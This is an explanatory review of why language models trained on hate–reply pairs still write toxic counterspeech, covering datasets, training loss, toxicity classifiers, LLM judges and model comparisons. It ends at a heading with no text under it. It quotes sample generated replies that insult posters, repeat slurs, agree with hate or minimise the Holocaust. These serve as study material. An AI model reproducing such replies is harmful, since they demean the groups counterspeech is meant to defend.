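# Toxicity in machine-generated counterspeech: why training on hate–reply pairs does not remove it, and what reduces it

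## Counterspeech and how models are trained to write it

Counterspeech is a reply that opposes hate speech. A person can write it, and so can a language model, which is a program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. Since about 2019, researchers have trained such models on hateful posts paired with replies opposing them, mostly hoping to give campaigners a quick first draft. Some of the models' drafts insult the person who wrote the hateful post, repeat its abuse, or agree with it.

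Neither "hate speech" nor "counterspeech" has a settled definition. *Machines Against Rage* (Bonaldi, 2025), a doctoral thesis on generated counterspeech, adopts the United Nations' definition of hate speech as communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, descent, gender or another part of their identity. The Dangerous Speech Project, a research group, defines counterspeech broadly as "any direct response to hateful or harmful speech that seeks to undermine it", as reported in The Future of Free Speech's *A Toolkit on Using Counterspeech to Tackle Online Hate Speech*. Bonaldi prefers a narrower definition, in which the reply must also be non-aggressive and use credible evidence, factual argument or another point of view. An insulting reply is not counterspeech under the narrow definition, so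 the question of how often counterspeech turns toxic is open only under the broad one.

Many people who write counterspeech are ordinary users. *Counterspeech*, a literature review by Buerger and Wright (2019), notes that many of them work alone, while others form groups to coordinate their replies and support each other. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) also train staff and volunteers, usually called operators, to watch social media and respond. Platforms' own moderators mostly delete posts and suspend accounts, but banned users can move elsewhere (many went from Twitter to Gab, a network with looser rules), and deletion raises free-speech objections.

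The argument for automating counterspeech is mainly about labour. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons: good replies take time, they require expertise, and long exposure to hateful material wears people down. For *CONAN* (Chung, Kuzmenko and colleagues, 2019), NGO operators took about eight minutes to write each reply, and the English replies averaged some 21 words. In a pilot session, the operators stopped being effective after three hours. Researchers who build generators generally describe them as tools for suggesting replies, with a human moderator or operator who edits the draft and decides whether to send it, and few want them to post unsupervised.

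### Strategies, and the advice against hostility

The usual list of strategies goes back to a study of Twitter that Susan Benesch and her collaborators ran from 2014 to 2016. They saw counterspeakers present facts, point out hypocrisy, warn of consequences, affiliate themselves with the author or the target, denounce the post, joke, use images, and adopt a kind or hostile tone. *Considerations for Successful Counterspeech*, a practical guide by Benesch, Ruths and colleagues, then sorted these strategies by how well they seemed to work.

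The guide recommends warning people about the consequences of what they post. University of Illinois students who had posted racist and misogynist tweets about their chancellor deleted many of them after alumni pointed out that employers could read them. The guide also recommends shaming, which means labelling a post as racist or misogynist and explaining why. In 2013 a man who had called the new Miss America an Arab apologised two days after other users called him a racist and corrected him. Empathy, humour and images are among the other recommended strategies. Chung and her CONAN co-authors later added the category "counter-questions" because operators so often asked the person who had posted the hate speech for evidence, or asked something meant to make that person think.

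Benesch and her co-authors advise against insults, slurs, profanity and name-calling. In the exchanges they read, hostile replies could harden the original author's position, escalate the rhetoric and put off others who might have joined in. They acknowledge that such hostility is hard to separate from shaming, since counterspeakers often swear while they shame, but they think the shaming would probably work better without the swearing. These findings are preliminary, because the study was qualitative and confined to one platform. It also counted an apology, a retraction or a deletion as success, although a person who deletes a tweet may carry on under a pseudonym.

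They discourage fact-checking as a way to influence the original author, because committed people tend to reinterpret a correction or find other evidence, though they accept that it may help an uninformed audience. The NGOs behind the later CONAN dataset, however, tell their operators to use credible evidence, and facts are the most common type of reply in its English data, at 38% of all the labels annotators assigned. Denouncing accounts for 19%, pointing out hypocrisy for 16%, questions for 12% and affiliation for 1%. Negative tone rounds to zero, so a model that faithfully reproduced the style of these replies would almost never be hostile.

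### The hate–reply pairs

A hate–reply pair is a hateful post and one reply written against it. A few datasets supply most of the pairs in this literature.

| Dataset | Hateful posts | Pairs | Origin of the posts | Origin of the replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONAN (English) | 408 | 3,864 | NGO trainers and operators | NGO operators |
| Reddit | 5,257 | 14,223 | Reddit users | Crowd workers |
| Gab | 14,614 | 41,580 | Gab users | Crowd workers |
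| MultiCONAN | – | 5,003 | NGO experts and a model | NGO experts and a model, with human editing |

CONAN deals only with hatred of Muslims. For each of three languages (English, French and Italian), two NGO trainers wrote about 50 short texts covering the standard arguments against Islam. Operators worked together in the NGO's offices and wrote up to five replies to each text, and some also wrote hateful texts of their own to answer. Chung and colleagues considered taking replies from the web but found that these often contain offensive language. Using invented posts also protected the operators, whom hostile users could otherwise have traced through their wording.

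The English figures in the table overstate how much the operators wrote. The operators wrote 1,288 replies to 136 hateful texts. Annotators then paraphrased each text twice and attached the same replies to each paraphrase, which tripled both numbers. In *CounterGeDi*, a study of steered generation, Saha, Singh and colleagues (2022) randomly split each of the first three datasets in the table into training, validation and test portions. If they split CONAN pair by pair, most replies in the test portion also occur in the training portion, attached to another wording of the same text.

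The Reddit and Gab data are larger and rougher. Qian, Bethke and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark Dataset for Learning to Intervene in Online Hate Speech*, searched ten subreddits and a month of Gab posts for hateful keywords and rebuilt the conversations around the matches. They then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, three per conversation, to mark the hateful posts and write a response of at most 140 characters. The instructions prohibited hate speech in the response and replies as general as "Please do not say that".

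The workers wrote 10,243 replies for Reddit and 31,487 for Gab. Because they answered whole conversations, there are again more pairs than replies, by about as many as we would expect if each reply were paired with every hateful post in its conversation. Many replies are duplicates, with only 7,641 distinct texts for Reddit and 21,747 for Gab. One of the most common approaches was to point out the offensive word and ask the poster to stop using it, and many replies read like a forum moderator's notice. Others express some understanding ("I understand your frustration, but…") before objecting.

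Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection*, built MultiCONAN to collect more expert-quality pairs covering more targets of hate, including Jews, women, migrants, disabled people and LGBT+ people. Twenty experts from two NGOs wrote 880 pairs. A model trained on these pairs then drafted new ones, and three student interns trained for the job corrected or discarded them. Newer datasets extend this format. One, included in the survey *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026), has 2,384 items in Basque, English, Italian and Spanish, each with background knowledge alongside the post and reply.

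### Pair training in one step

A language model first learns to predict words in a very large body of text. Pair training then continues this process on hate–reply pairs, so the model learns to imitate the replies.

One example in the CONAN paper pairs the post "I hate Muslims. They should not exist." with a reply that begins "Muslims are human too." Suppose training has reached the third word of the reply. The model receives the post and the words "Muslims are", and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. (Real models use word fragments, but the procedure is the same.) Suppose it gives "people" 0.10, "human" 0.05 and "violent" 0.04, with the rest spread over thousands of other words (these numbers are invented). The reference reply has "human" here, so the error at this step is −log 0.05, or about 3.0 with natural logarithms. The training algorithm calculates how each of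 the model's internal weights affects this error and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. If the probability of "human" eventually rises to 0.20, the error falls to about 1.6. The algorithm does the same for "too", with "human" added to the input, and for each remaining word of the reply.

Adding up the steps gives the loss for one pair, the quantity that training tries to make small:

loss = −Σₜ log P(wordₜ | post, word₁, …, wordₜ₋₁)

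The model always predicts each word from the earlier words of the reference reply, even if it would have generated different ones. Qian and colleagues write the objective equivalently as maximising the log-probability of the replies over the whole dataset. Only the probability of the reference word enters the sum. In the example, "violent" and "people" affect the objective only by taking up probability that could have gone to "human", and no term treats either word as worse than the other.

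After training, a decoding procedure turns the probabilities into text. It can pick the most likely word each time, which tends to produce repetitive replies, or it can sample, drawing each word at random in proportion to its probability. With plain sampling and the invented numbers above, "violent" would come up about once in 25 draws. A common variant, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of words whose probabilities together reach a threshold, which Fanton and her co-authors set at 0.9.

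Prompting does not change the model's weights. In zero-shot prompting, the user asks the model for a reply to the post, and in few-shot prompting the request also includes a few example pairs. Prompting works well only with models large enough to follow such requests, which is one reason early studies relied on training with hate–reply pairs.

Those studies repeatedly use three older models, all tiny by 2026 standards. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a general next-word predictor trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. DialoGPT is Microsoft's conversational version of GPT-2, trained on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. Flan-T5 is a Google model that takes text as input and returns text, with additional training on many tasks phrased as instructions.

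### What makes a generated reply toxic

"Toxic" covers three different faults in this setting, and a remedy for one need not touch the others.

A reply can be right to oppose a hateful post and still insult the person who wrote it. The CONAN paper gives an example of what operators should avoid, a response that calls the writer a "stupid backwards thinking idiot" for believing bad things about Islam. Benesch and her co-authors expect this kind of reply to backfire.

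A reply can repeat the abuse that a post aimed at a group. Bonaldi quotes a Twitter exchange in which a man uses a misogynist word for someone's girlfriend, and the reply uses the same word for his mother. That reply both insults the man and demeans women. Other cases are less clear. One crowd worker's reply spells out a homophobic slur to say that it is not permitted, while another refers only to "the C word". Both replies object to a slur, but only the first repeats it to the group it targets. A model trained on the pairs learns to imitate both.

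A reply can also agree with the hate. Fanton and her co-authors tried a version of GPT-2 they had trained on arguments from a debating website, with no hate–reply pairs. Given a post that called for killing all Jews, it produced a reply about the "many alternatives to removing jews", such as converting them to Buddhism. This is a valid counter-argument only in the narrow sense that it opposes the killing, and it still treats Jews as a problem to be got rid of. The reply contains no insult or slur, so a toxicity classifier that looks mainly for rude words could easily pass it.

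## What automatic toxicity scores measure

Nearly every figure for toxicity in generated counterspeech comes from a classifier, a model that takes a text and returns a number between 0 and 1. The classifiers in common use are Perspective, Detoxify and a model trained on the HateXplain dataset. Researchers normally give all three only the reply, without the hateful post it answers.

### Perspective, Detoxify and HateXplain

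Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered Perspective for free since 2017. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive others out of the conversation. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the tool. They point out that annotators labelling the training data could mark a comment as toxic for its rudeness alone or its likely effect alone, although the definition requires both. They also cite a study in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds made them spend less time there, which casts doubt on the idea that toxicity drives people away.

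Jigsaw normalised Perspective scores against a collection of texts that was half toxic, so a score expresses the model's confidence that a text is toxic under an even split that no real forum has. A score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of readers would object, or that the text is twice as bad as one scoring 0.4. Jigsaw also retrained the model without documenting every update. When researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a popular test set, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way.

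Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests in February, and its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as the last day of service. After that, nobody will be able to check old scores or produce new ones to compare with them. Some scores will remain available because Hartmann and colleagues have published them for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets.

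Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative. Its developer, Unitary, trained it on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran on Kaggle, a data-science website, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. One of the competitions used about two million comments from the Civil Comments platform, according to Jigsaw's *Research* page. Detoxify's documentation warns that it scores swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", which is a problem for counterspeech, where intent is central.

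*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) is a dataset of 20,148 posts collected from Twitter and Gab using a list of keywords. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. For posts that most of them called hateful or offensive, workers also highlighted the words that justified the label, and the researchers trained some models to give those words more weight. The model that counterspeech researchers use, Hate-speech-CNERG's *bert-base-uncased-hatexplain-rationale-two*, merges "hateful" and "offensive" into a single class. This class contains 59% of the posts with a majority label, and 80% of those from Gab. The model's two class scores add up to 1, so a non-toxic score of 0.64 is the same as a toxic score of 0.36.

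Many HateXplain labels are questionable. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a newer model disagreed with the label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed the disagreements and attributed 335 of them to problems with the label. Some posts marked "normal" contained derogatory language about a group. The researchers reviewed only the disagreements, so the overall share of bad labels is unknown.

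### Objecting to a slur and naming a group

A classifier could easily give a high toxicity score to a reply that is not hostile. Two invented examples are "'Retarded' is a hurtful word, please don't use it about anyone" and "Most Muslims in this town were born here, and they worry about rent and schools like the rest of us."

The reply about "retarded" mentions an abusive word without using it. Counterspeakers often do this because they have to refer to what they are objecting to. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared 1,826 replies with the hateful or misleading posts they answered. The longest run of words that a reply shared with its post averaged 3.4 words. They then tested several classifiers on hateful posts and on replies by human experts. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of the replies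 (±7.5 percentage points) and missed 37% of the hateful posts. Its separate insult score flagged 4% of the replies but missed 61% of the posts.

GPT-4, prompted to do the same job, wrongly flagged 9% of the replies and missed 20% of the hateful posts. It made more errors when it failed to recognise a mention. On hate speech and misinformation together, it flagged 16% of the replies whose mentions it had misread, against 5% of the rest. Gligorić and colleagues then added to the prompt an explanation of the distinction between use and mention, worked examples, and a request to reason step by step. False alarms on hate speech fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of hateful posts that GPT-4 caught fell only from 80% to 78%. They also report that replies containing quotation marks are misclassified more often, but their percentages for hate speech fit a sample with only seven such replies,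 too few to rely on.

The same problem could inflate scores for human replies. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) uses Perspective to score counterspeech in Reddit's hate forums, where people often quote slurs.

The reply about Muslims is prone to a different error. If most of the training texts that name a group are abusive, a classifier can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of abuse. In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Training on HateXplain could lead a classifier to make the same mistake, since the three content words that workers highlighted most in its hateful posts were two slurs and "moslems". These words occur in 30% of the hateful posts.

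Mathew and colleagues tested for this bias by measuring how reliably a model scores normal posts that mention a group below toxic posts that do not. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their best model reached 0.745 across ten groups. The same model without training on the highlighted words reached 0.709, so the highlights helped somewhat, but even the better model often scored a harmless post about a minority above a toxic one.

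### Why CONAN's scores look so bad

Group-name bias may explain why, in CounterGeDi, a model trained on CONAN scored as more toxic than one trained on Reddit data. Saha and colleagues trained DialoGPT on each dataset separately. Without any steering, its replies had average HateXplain non-toxicity scores of 0.64 on CONAN and 0.82 on Reddit. We would expect the reverse, because NGO operators wrote CONAN's replies and crowd workers wrote the Reddit ones.

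In *On Zero-Shot Counterspeech Generation by LLMs*, Saha, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied the same classifier to models they had not trained on hate–reply pairs. The table gives both sets of results on the toxic scale, where lower is better.

| Model | Pair training | CONAN | MultiCONAN | Reddit | Gab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, medium | Yes | 0.36 | – | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| DialoGPT, large | No | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
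| GPT-2, large | No | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Flan-T5, large | No | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT | No | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

CONAN has the worst score in every row and for the six smaller model versions in the zero-shot study. The gap appears even without pair training on the experts' replies, so that training cannot be the cause. The posts themselves are a more likely cause. Every hateful post in CONAN is about Muslims, and it is hard to argue against such a post without writing "Muslims" or "Islam", whereas a reply to a Reddit post can ask the user to stop using an offensive word. If HateXplain gives a higher score to any text that mentions Muslims, CONAN replies will score worse even when they are civil.

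This explanation is an inference that the figures only partly support. MultiCONAN's posts also attack named groups, but they target several groups, whereas CONAN's target Muslims. If any group name were enough to raise the score, MultiCONAN should score about as high as CONAN. ChatGPT's score on MultiCONAN is 0.15, much closer to its 0.13 on Reddit than to its 0.23 on CONAN. So for this explanation to hold, the bias would have to be stronger for Muslims than for most of the other groups. That is plausible, given how often workers highlighted "moslems", and classifiers do treat groups differently. In tests by Gligorić and colleagues, GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 14% of replies to hatred of Jews, 7% for Muslims, 2% for women and 0.4% for migrants.

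A penalty for naming Muslims explains DialoGPT's scores less well than ChatGPT's. Without pair training, the large version of DialoGPT has a toxicity gap of 0.30 between CONAN and Reddit, three times ChatGPT's. A fixed penalty for one word would produce such different gaps only if DialoGPT named Muslims far more often than ChatGPT does, which seems unlikely. Some of DialoGPT's replies to CONAN posts are probably hostile.

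It would be easy to test this directly by replacing "Muslims" with "people" in the generated replies and scoring them again, or by scoring the operators' own replies. Neither paper's results include such a test, so the difference between 0.64 and 0.82 is no evidence that training on CONAN makes a model ruder than training on Reddit.

### Polite agreement, and judges that read the post

Low scores can also be misleading. If a post calls for deporting all Muslims and a model replies "I completely agree with you," a classifier that receives only the reply cannot detect that it endorses hate, because the words are harmless on their own. Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective systematically misses hate that depends on background knowledge.

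A reply can score low on toxicity without being counterspeech. DialoGPT's Reddit replies have the lowest toxicity score in the table, but when Saha and colleagues used a classifier that estimates whether a text is counterspeech, those replies averaged 0.08, against 0.85 for ChatGPT's. In one sample exchange, DialoGPT answered a post about Muslims "invading" with a rambling joke about a missed reference. The counterspeech classifier is imperfect, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.7, but the difference is too large for its errors to explain.

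A language model prompted to act as a judge can read the post and the reply together. In *A Multi-Aspect Framework for Counter Narrative Evaluation using Large Language Models*, Jones, Mo and colleagues (2024) had models score replies on five aspects drawn from NGO guidelines and found that the scores aligned strongly with human scores.

In a more demanding test from November 2026, *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin) compared 12 open-weight models with the five specialists who rated replies for the CSEval benchmark on relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and whether someone could use them without editing. It measured agreement on 1,400 human-written replies with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises small disagreements less than large ones. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when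 they always agree. The best model reached 0.11 on aggressiveness, the quality closest to toxicity. The best result for any quality was 0.19, for coherence. Four of the models gave every reply the same score, 1, in 47 of their 48 test configurations.

The models were better at ranking replies than at matching the experts' scores. One reached a rank correlation of 0.43 with the experts on aggressiveness, but its kappa was only 0.07. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the replies, while kappa requires similar scores. This difference may partly explain why earlier studies sounded more optimistic.

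I would not attribute all of the disagreement to the models, because the experts scored harshly. They gave 95% of the replies a 1 or 2 out of 5 for coherence, even though CSEval treats those replies as its gold standard. A model that scored mostly in the upper half of the scale would disagree with nearly all of these ratings even if it ranked the replies in the same order. Alali and colleagues also converted the scores into comparisons between two replies to the same post, which removes this problem, but the best kappa for aggressiveness then rose only to 0.23.

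In direct comparisons of this kind, the models agreed with one another much more than with people. OLMo 2 32B, one of the strongest judges, had an average kappa of 0.39 with the other models and 0.11 with the experts. Unanimous agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026) uses a panel of three small models to score each reply, with the hateful post as context, and measures how well the judges agree with each other. One of the three, Llama 3.1 8B, was among the four models that gave constant scores in the November study, though the prompt in *Deconstructing Stereotypes* includes an explicit instruction to use the full scale.

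The November results do not show how good the best current judges are. Alali and colleagues excluded closed models because results from them are hard to replicate, and the newest model they tested dates from early 2025. In CSEval's original experiments, GPT-4 performed much better than the open-weight models.

### Reading a toxicity figure

Two scores are comparable only if the same classifier produced them on the same dataset. If a method lowers the average HateXplain score on CONAN from 0.36 to 0.32, that is some evidence that its replies are calmer. Scores of 0.36 on CONAN and 0.18 on Reddit are not evidence that the Reddit replies are calmer, and a HateXplain score can't be compared with a Perspective score. Perspective scores from different years may not be comparable even on identical text.

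An average score is also different from the share of replies that count as toxic. If ten replies all score 0.36, their average is 0.36 and none counts as toxic at a threshold of 0.5. If four score 0.9 and six score zero, the average is the same, but 40% count as toxic. The HateXplain figures above are averages. When a paper reports a share instead, the result depends on the threshold it uses.

If researchers use the same classifier to improve a model and to grade it, a better score may only mean that the model has learned to avoid words the classifier penalises, including the names of the groups the counterspeech is supposed to defend.

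## Comparisons of human, prompted and pair-trained replies

Replies from pair-trained models usually get somewhat higher toxicity scores than the crowd workers' replies they imitate, though most of the gaps are small. Replies from large chat models that researchers only prompt tend to score lower than human replies. Many replies from very small models politely agree with the hateful post, which toxicity scores mostly don't detect.

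### Pair-trained models and crowd workers

*CROWDCOUNTER* (Saha, Datta and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct comparison of pair-trained models with people, scoring both with the same HateXplain classifier. Its new dataset, also called CrowdCounter, contains 3,435 pairs. The 1,325 hateful posts come from Gab, and workers on Mechanical Turk wrote the replies. Each worker had to follow one of six assigned strategies, such as warning of consequences or asking a question. The instructions ruled out insults, slurs, profanity and threats of offline punishment. The website rejected replies that were very short, ungrammatical or nearly identical to a common earlier one, and an expert checked three replies from each batch.

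Saha and colleagues then trained four models on CrowdCounter and, separately, on about 2,000 pairs each from the older Reddit and Gab datasets. Two of them, DialoGPT and Flan-T5, are small, with a few hundred million parameters (adjustable weights). The other two, Meta's chat models Llama-2 and Llama-3, have 7 billion and 8 billion. The table gives average toxicity scores, where lower is better.

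| Who wrote the replies | Gab | Reddit | CrowdCounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| DialoGPT | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Llama-2 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The models score higher than the workers in nine of the twelve comparisons, but the median gap is only 0.02. Flan-T5 scores about the same as the workers on all three datasets. The Llama models score higher than the workers in every comparison, by 0.02 to 0.06.

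I would not put much weight on a gap of 0.02. The workers' averages come from 3,435 pairs sampled from each whole dataset, while the models answered only the test posts, so the workers and models were not replying to the same set of posts. If the test posts contained more slurs or named more groups, the models' replies would tend to score higher for that reason alone. Training details also affect the scores. In CounterGeDi, the same version of DialoGPT scored 0.18 on Reddit data with the same classifier, against 0.26 here. That difference of 0.08 is larger than every gap between models and workers except DialoGPT's own.

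The sample replies show what can go wrong. Llama-2's reply to one antisemitic poster included the line "You are a disgrace to the sport and to humanity." An attempt at humor from Llama-3 included advice to make non-Muslim friends too, because "you don't want to be a ghetto with only one race and religion". Another Llama-3 reply repeated an insult in order to deny it: "It is not true that the black people are garbage."

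### How the requested strategy changes the score

Saha and colleagues also trained the models with prompts that named a counterspeech strategy, then asked them for replies using each one. Toxicity differs much more between strategies than between models and workers.

| Strategy requested | DialoGPT | Flan-T5 | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of consequences | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
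| Empathy | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Shaming | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Contradiction | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Humour | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Question | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Prompting for a question raised every model's toxicity score compared with requesting no strategy on the same posts. Llama-3's score nearly doubled, from 0.16 to 0.30. Prompting for humour raised the score for every model except DialoGPT, which did not change. Prompting for a warning lowered the score for all four models, by between 29% and 65%. Empathy and shaming lowered the scores of only the Llama models and slightly raised those of DialoGPT and Flan-T5, although Saha and colleagues write that both strategies reduce toxicity.

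Questions are, surprisingly, more toxic than shaming, probably in part because a question has to address the subject of the post. Llama-3 answered someone who had mocked a "limey accent" by asking, "Do you have a problem with people who are British?" Flan-T5 repeated the word "retarded" to a poster who had used it. A warning can avoid both group names and slurs. One of Llama-3's warnings included the lines "You can be banned for this. The internet is permanent," which would fit almost any hateful post. Llama-3's warnings were also less varied than its replies with any other strategy.

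Some of the difference between strategies probably comes from the classifier's sensitivity to slurs and group names. Scoring the workers' replies by strategy would help settle this, but Saha and colleagues report only one overall average for the workers. If human questions also averaged around 0.25, the models' questions would be no more hostile than people's.

### Prompting compared with pair training

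CrowdCounter compares pair-trained models with people, but not with the same models before training. Muhammad, Frenda and Abercrombie (2026) made that comparison in *Counterspeech Generation using Small Language Models*. They tested six models of 135 million to 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop: Google's Gemma 2, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.2 and three sizes of Hugging Face's SmolLM. They pooled 11,651 English pairs from CONAN, MultiCONAN and two related datasets and used about 9,400 for training.

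Each of the six models wrote replies in four ways. The average Detoxify scores were 0.046 zero-shot, 0.052 with one example pair in the prompt, 0.075 with 20 example pairs, and 0.098 after pair training. Results for the individual models are in an appendix. The table combines them with human ratings of the one-example replies.

| Model | Zero-shot | One example | 20 examples | Pair training | Rated as supporting the hate | Rated as hostile |
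|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.7% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| SmolLM, 1.7B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolLM, 360M | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 17.0% | 8.1% |
| SmolLM, 135M | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 36.7% | 10.0% |

Pair training brought all six models to nearly the same toxicity score, between 0.09 and 0.11. Gemma and the Llama models rose sharply from zero-shot scores of 0.01 or 0.02. The smallest SmolLM hardly moved from its zero-shot score, and it scored lower after pair training than with 20 examples in the prompt. The obvious explanation is that the models learned to match the toxicity of the training replies. However, Muhammad and colleagues did not run the human replies through Detoxify, so their results cannot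 confirm this or show whether any model's replies are more toxic than people's.

Every model scored higher for toxicity with 20 human hate–reply pairs in the prompt than with none. The pairs include hateful posts as well as replies, so the models may have picked up wording from either.

Muhammad and colleagues call the increase after pair training marginal, and it is small on a scale from 0 to 1. Two features of the experiment make the contrast with prompting harder to interpret. The system prompt asked for a factual, empathetic and respectful reply, so the prompted models' low scores show how models behave when explicitly asked to be calm. The paper also describes training the "base version" of each model. If this means a version without chat training, the pair-trained models were built from different models than the prompted ones, and the pairs did not cause the whole increase.

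Refusals do not explain the low scores of the prompted models. The smaller Llama refused in 10.1% of cases, typically with a reply like "I cannot generate harmful content", and the larger one in 4.5%. The other models almost never refused. Even if every refusal scored zero, leaving them out would raise the smaller Llama's average only from 0.020 to about 0.022. The Llama models also had some extra help, because their one-example prompts put "Debunk the claim:" before each hateful statement and the other models' prompts did not.

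A lower toxicity score before pair training is not always better. In the zero-shot study by Saha and colleagues, the medium version of DialoGPT had a toxicity score of 0.07 on Reddit posts, compared with 0.26 after pair training in CrowdCounter. But few of its replies before pair training were counterspeech, and its average score on the counterspeech classifier rose from 0.08 to 0.32 with training. Some of the added toxicity probably came from the model starting to talk about the subject.

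### Replies that politely agree

The human ratings in the table show a problem that Detoxify largely failed to detect. Muhammad and colleagues recruited 54 people through Prolific, a site for finding research participants. Each person rated five replies from each model, giving 270 ratings per model. They labelled each reply as supporting the hate, hostile, indifferent, constructive or empathetic.

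Raters judged that 36.7% of the replies from the smallest SmolLM supported the hateful post and that a further 10% were hostile, yet the model's average toxicity score for replies written in the same way was only 0.12. They judged that one in ten replies from SmolLM 1.7B supported the hate, although its toxicity score was only 0.05. They rated about 95% of Gemma's replies as constructive or empathetic.

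Many of the bad replies contain nothing rude. For example, the smallest SmolLM generated "I completely agree with this sentiment". Another reply, to a post joking that the Nazis had failed to kill enough Jews, included the claim that "the number 6,000 is an exaggeration; many more survived" and a recommendation to be accurate about historical events. Raters gave this reply four different labels, ranging from supporting the hate to constructive.

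Such disagreement was common, and Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.19 for these labels. The percentages are therefore rough, but the gap between 0.4% and 36.7% is too large for noisy ratings to explain. Some replies may have agreed with the hate because of a general failure to follow the task. In a separate set of ratings, 32% of the smallest model's replies were classed as gibberish or irrelevant.

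No one rated the pair-trained replies. Pair training could well have helped the smallest models, because nearly all the replies they would have learned from oppose the hateful post. If a model stopped writing "I completely agree" and started writing blunt objections, its replies would be more useful as counterspeech even if its Detoxify score stayed the same.

### Do larger models write more toxic replies?

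The abstract of the zero-shot study states that toxicity rises by 25% with model size, but the study's results support this almost only for GPT-2. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of harmful content and language models, repeats the warning that larger models risk writing more toxic counterspeech.

| Model, from smallest to largest version | MultiCONAN | CONAN | Gab | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
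| GPT-2 | 0.13, 0.18, 0.19 | 0.20, 0.23, 0.21 | 0.15, 0.19, 0.19 | 0.12, 0.14, 0.16 |
| DialoGPT | 0.24, 0.19, 0.28 | 0.31, 0.24, 0.37 | 0.09, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.07, 0.07, 0.07 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.18, 0.21, 0.18 | 0.26, 0.25, 0.22 | 0.16, 0.20, 0.16 | 0.12, 0.16, 0.11 |

GPT-2's toxicity score rises from the smallest version to the largest on three datasets and barely changes on CONAN. DialoGPT's score is flat on Gab and Reddit. On the other two, its largest version is the most toxic and its medium version the least. Flan-T5 shows no consistent trend. The study reports an increase with size for both GPT-2 and DialoGPT in its introduction, but only for GPT-2 in its results section. ChatGPT, which is much larger than any of these models, scores lower than the largest GPT-2 on every dataset except CONAN.

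The way Saha and colleagues ran the models may explain GPT-2's results. They gave ChatGPT a system message stating that it generates counterspeech, but they gave GPT-2 only the hateful post. GPT-2 continues whatever text it receives. Larger versions do this more convincingly, and a convincing continuation of a hateful post may well be hateful too.

When the prompt asks for counterspeech, larger models seem to do better. In the 2026 study, raters called 47% of replies from the smallest SmolLM hostile or supportive of the hate, compared with 25% from the middle one and 17% from the largest. For Llama 3.2, the share fell from 8% at 1 billion parameters to 4% at 3 billion. Muhammad and colleagues suggest that models under 1 billion parameters may be too small for the task.

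How developers train a model matters as well. SmolLM 1.7B gave bad replies about twice as often as the smaller Llama 1B, and Gemma 2B did better than Llama 3B. After pair training, the differences in toxicity between model sizes almost disappeared.

The CrowdCounter results can't separate the effect of model size from the effects of training choices. The Llama models are roughly 30 times the size of Flan-T5 and usually scored higher, but Saha, Datta and their co-authors trained them for two passes through the data and the smaller models for five. They also compressed the Llama models to fit their hardware and updated only a small set of added weights.

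### Politeness and specificity

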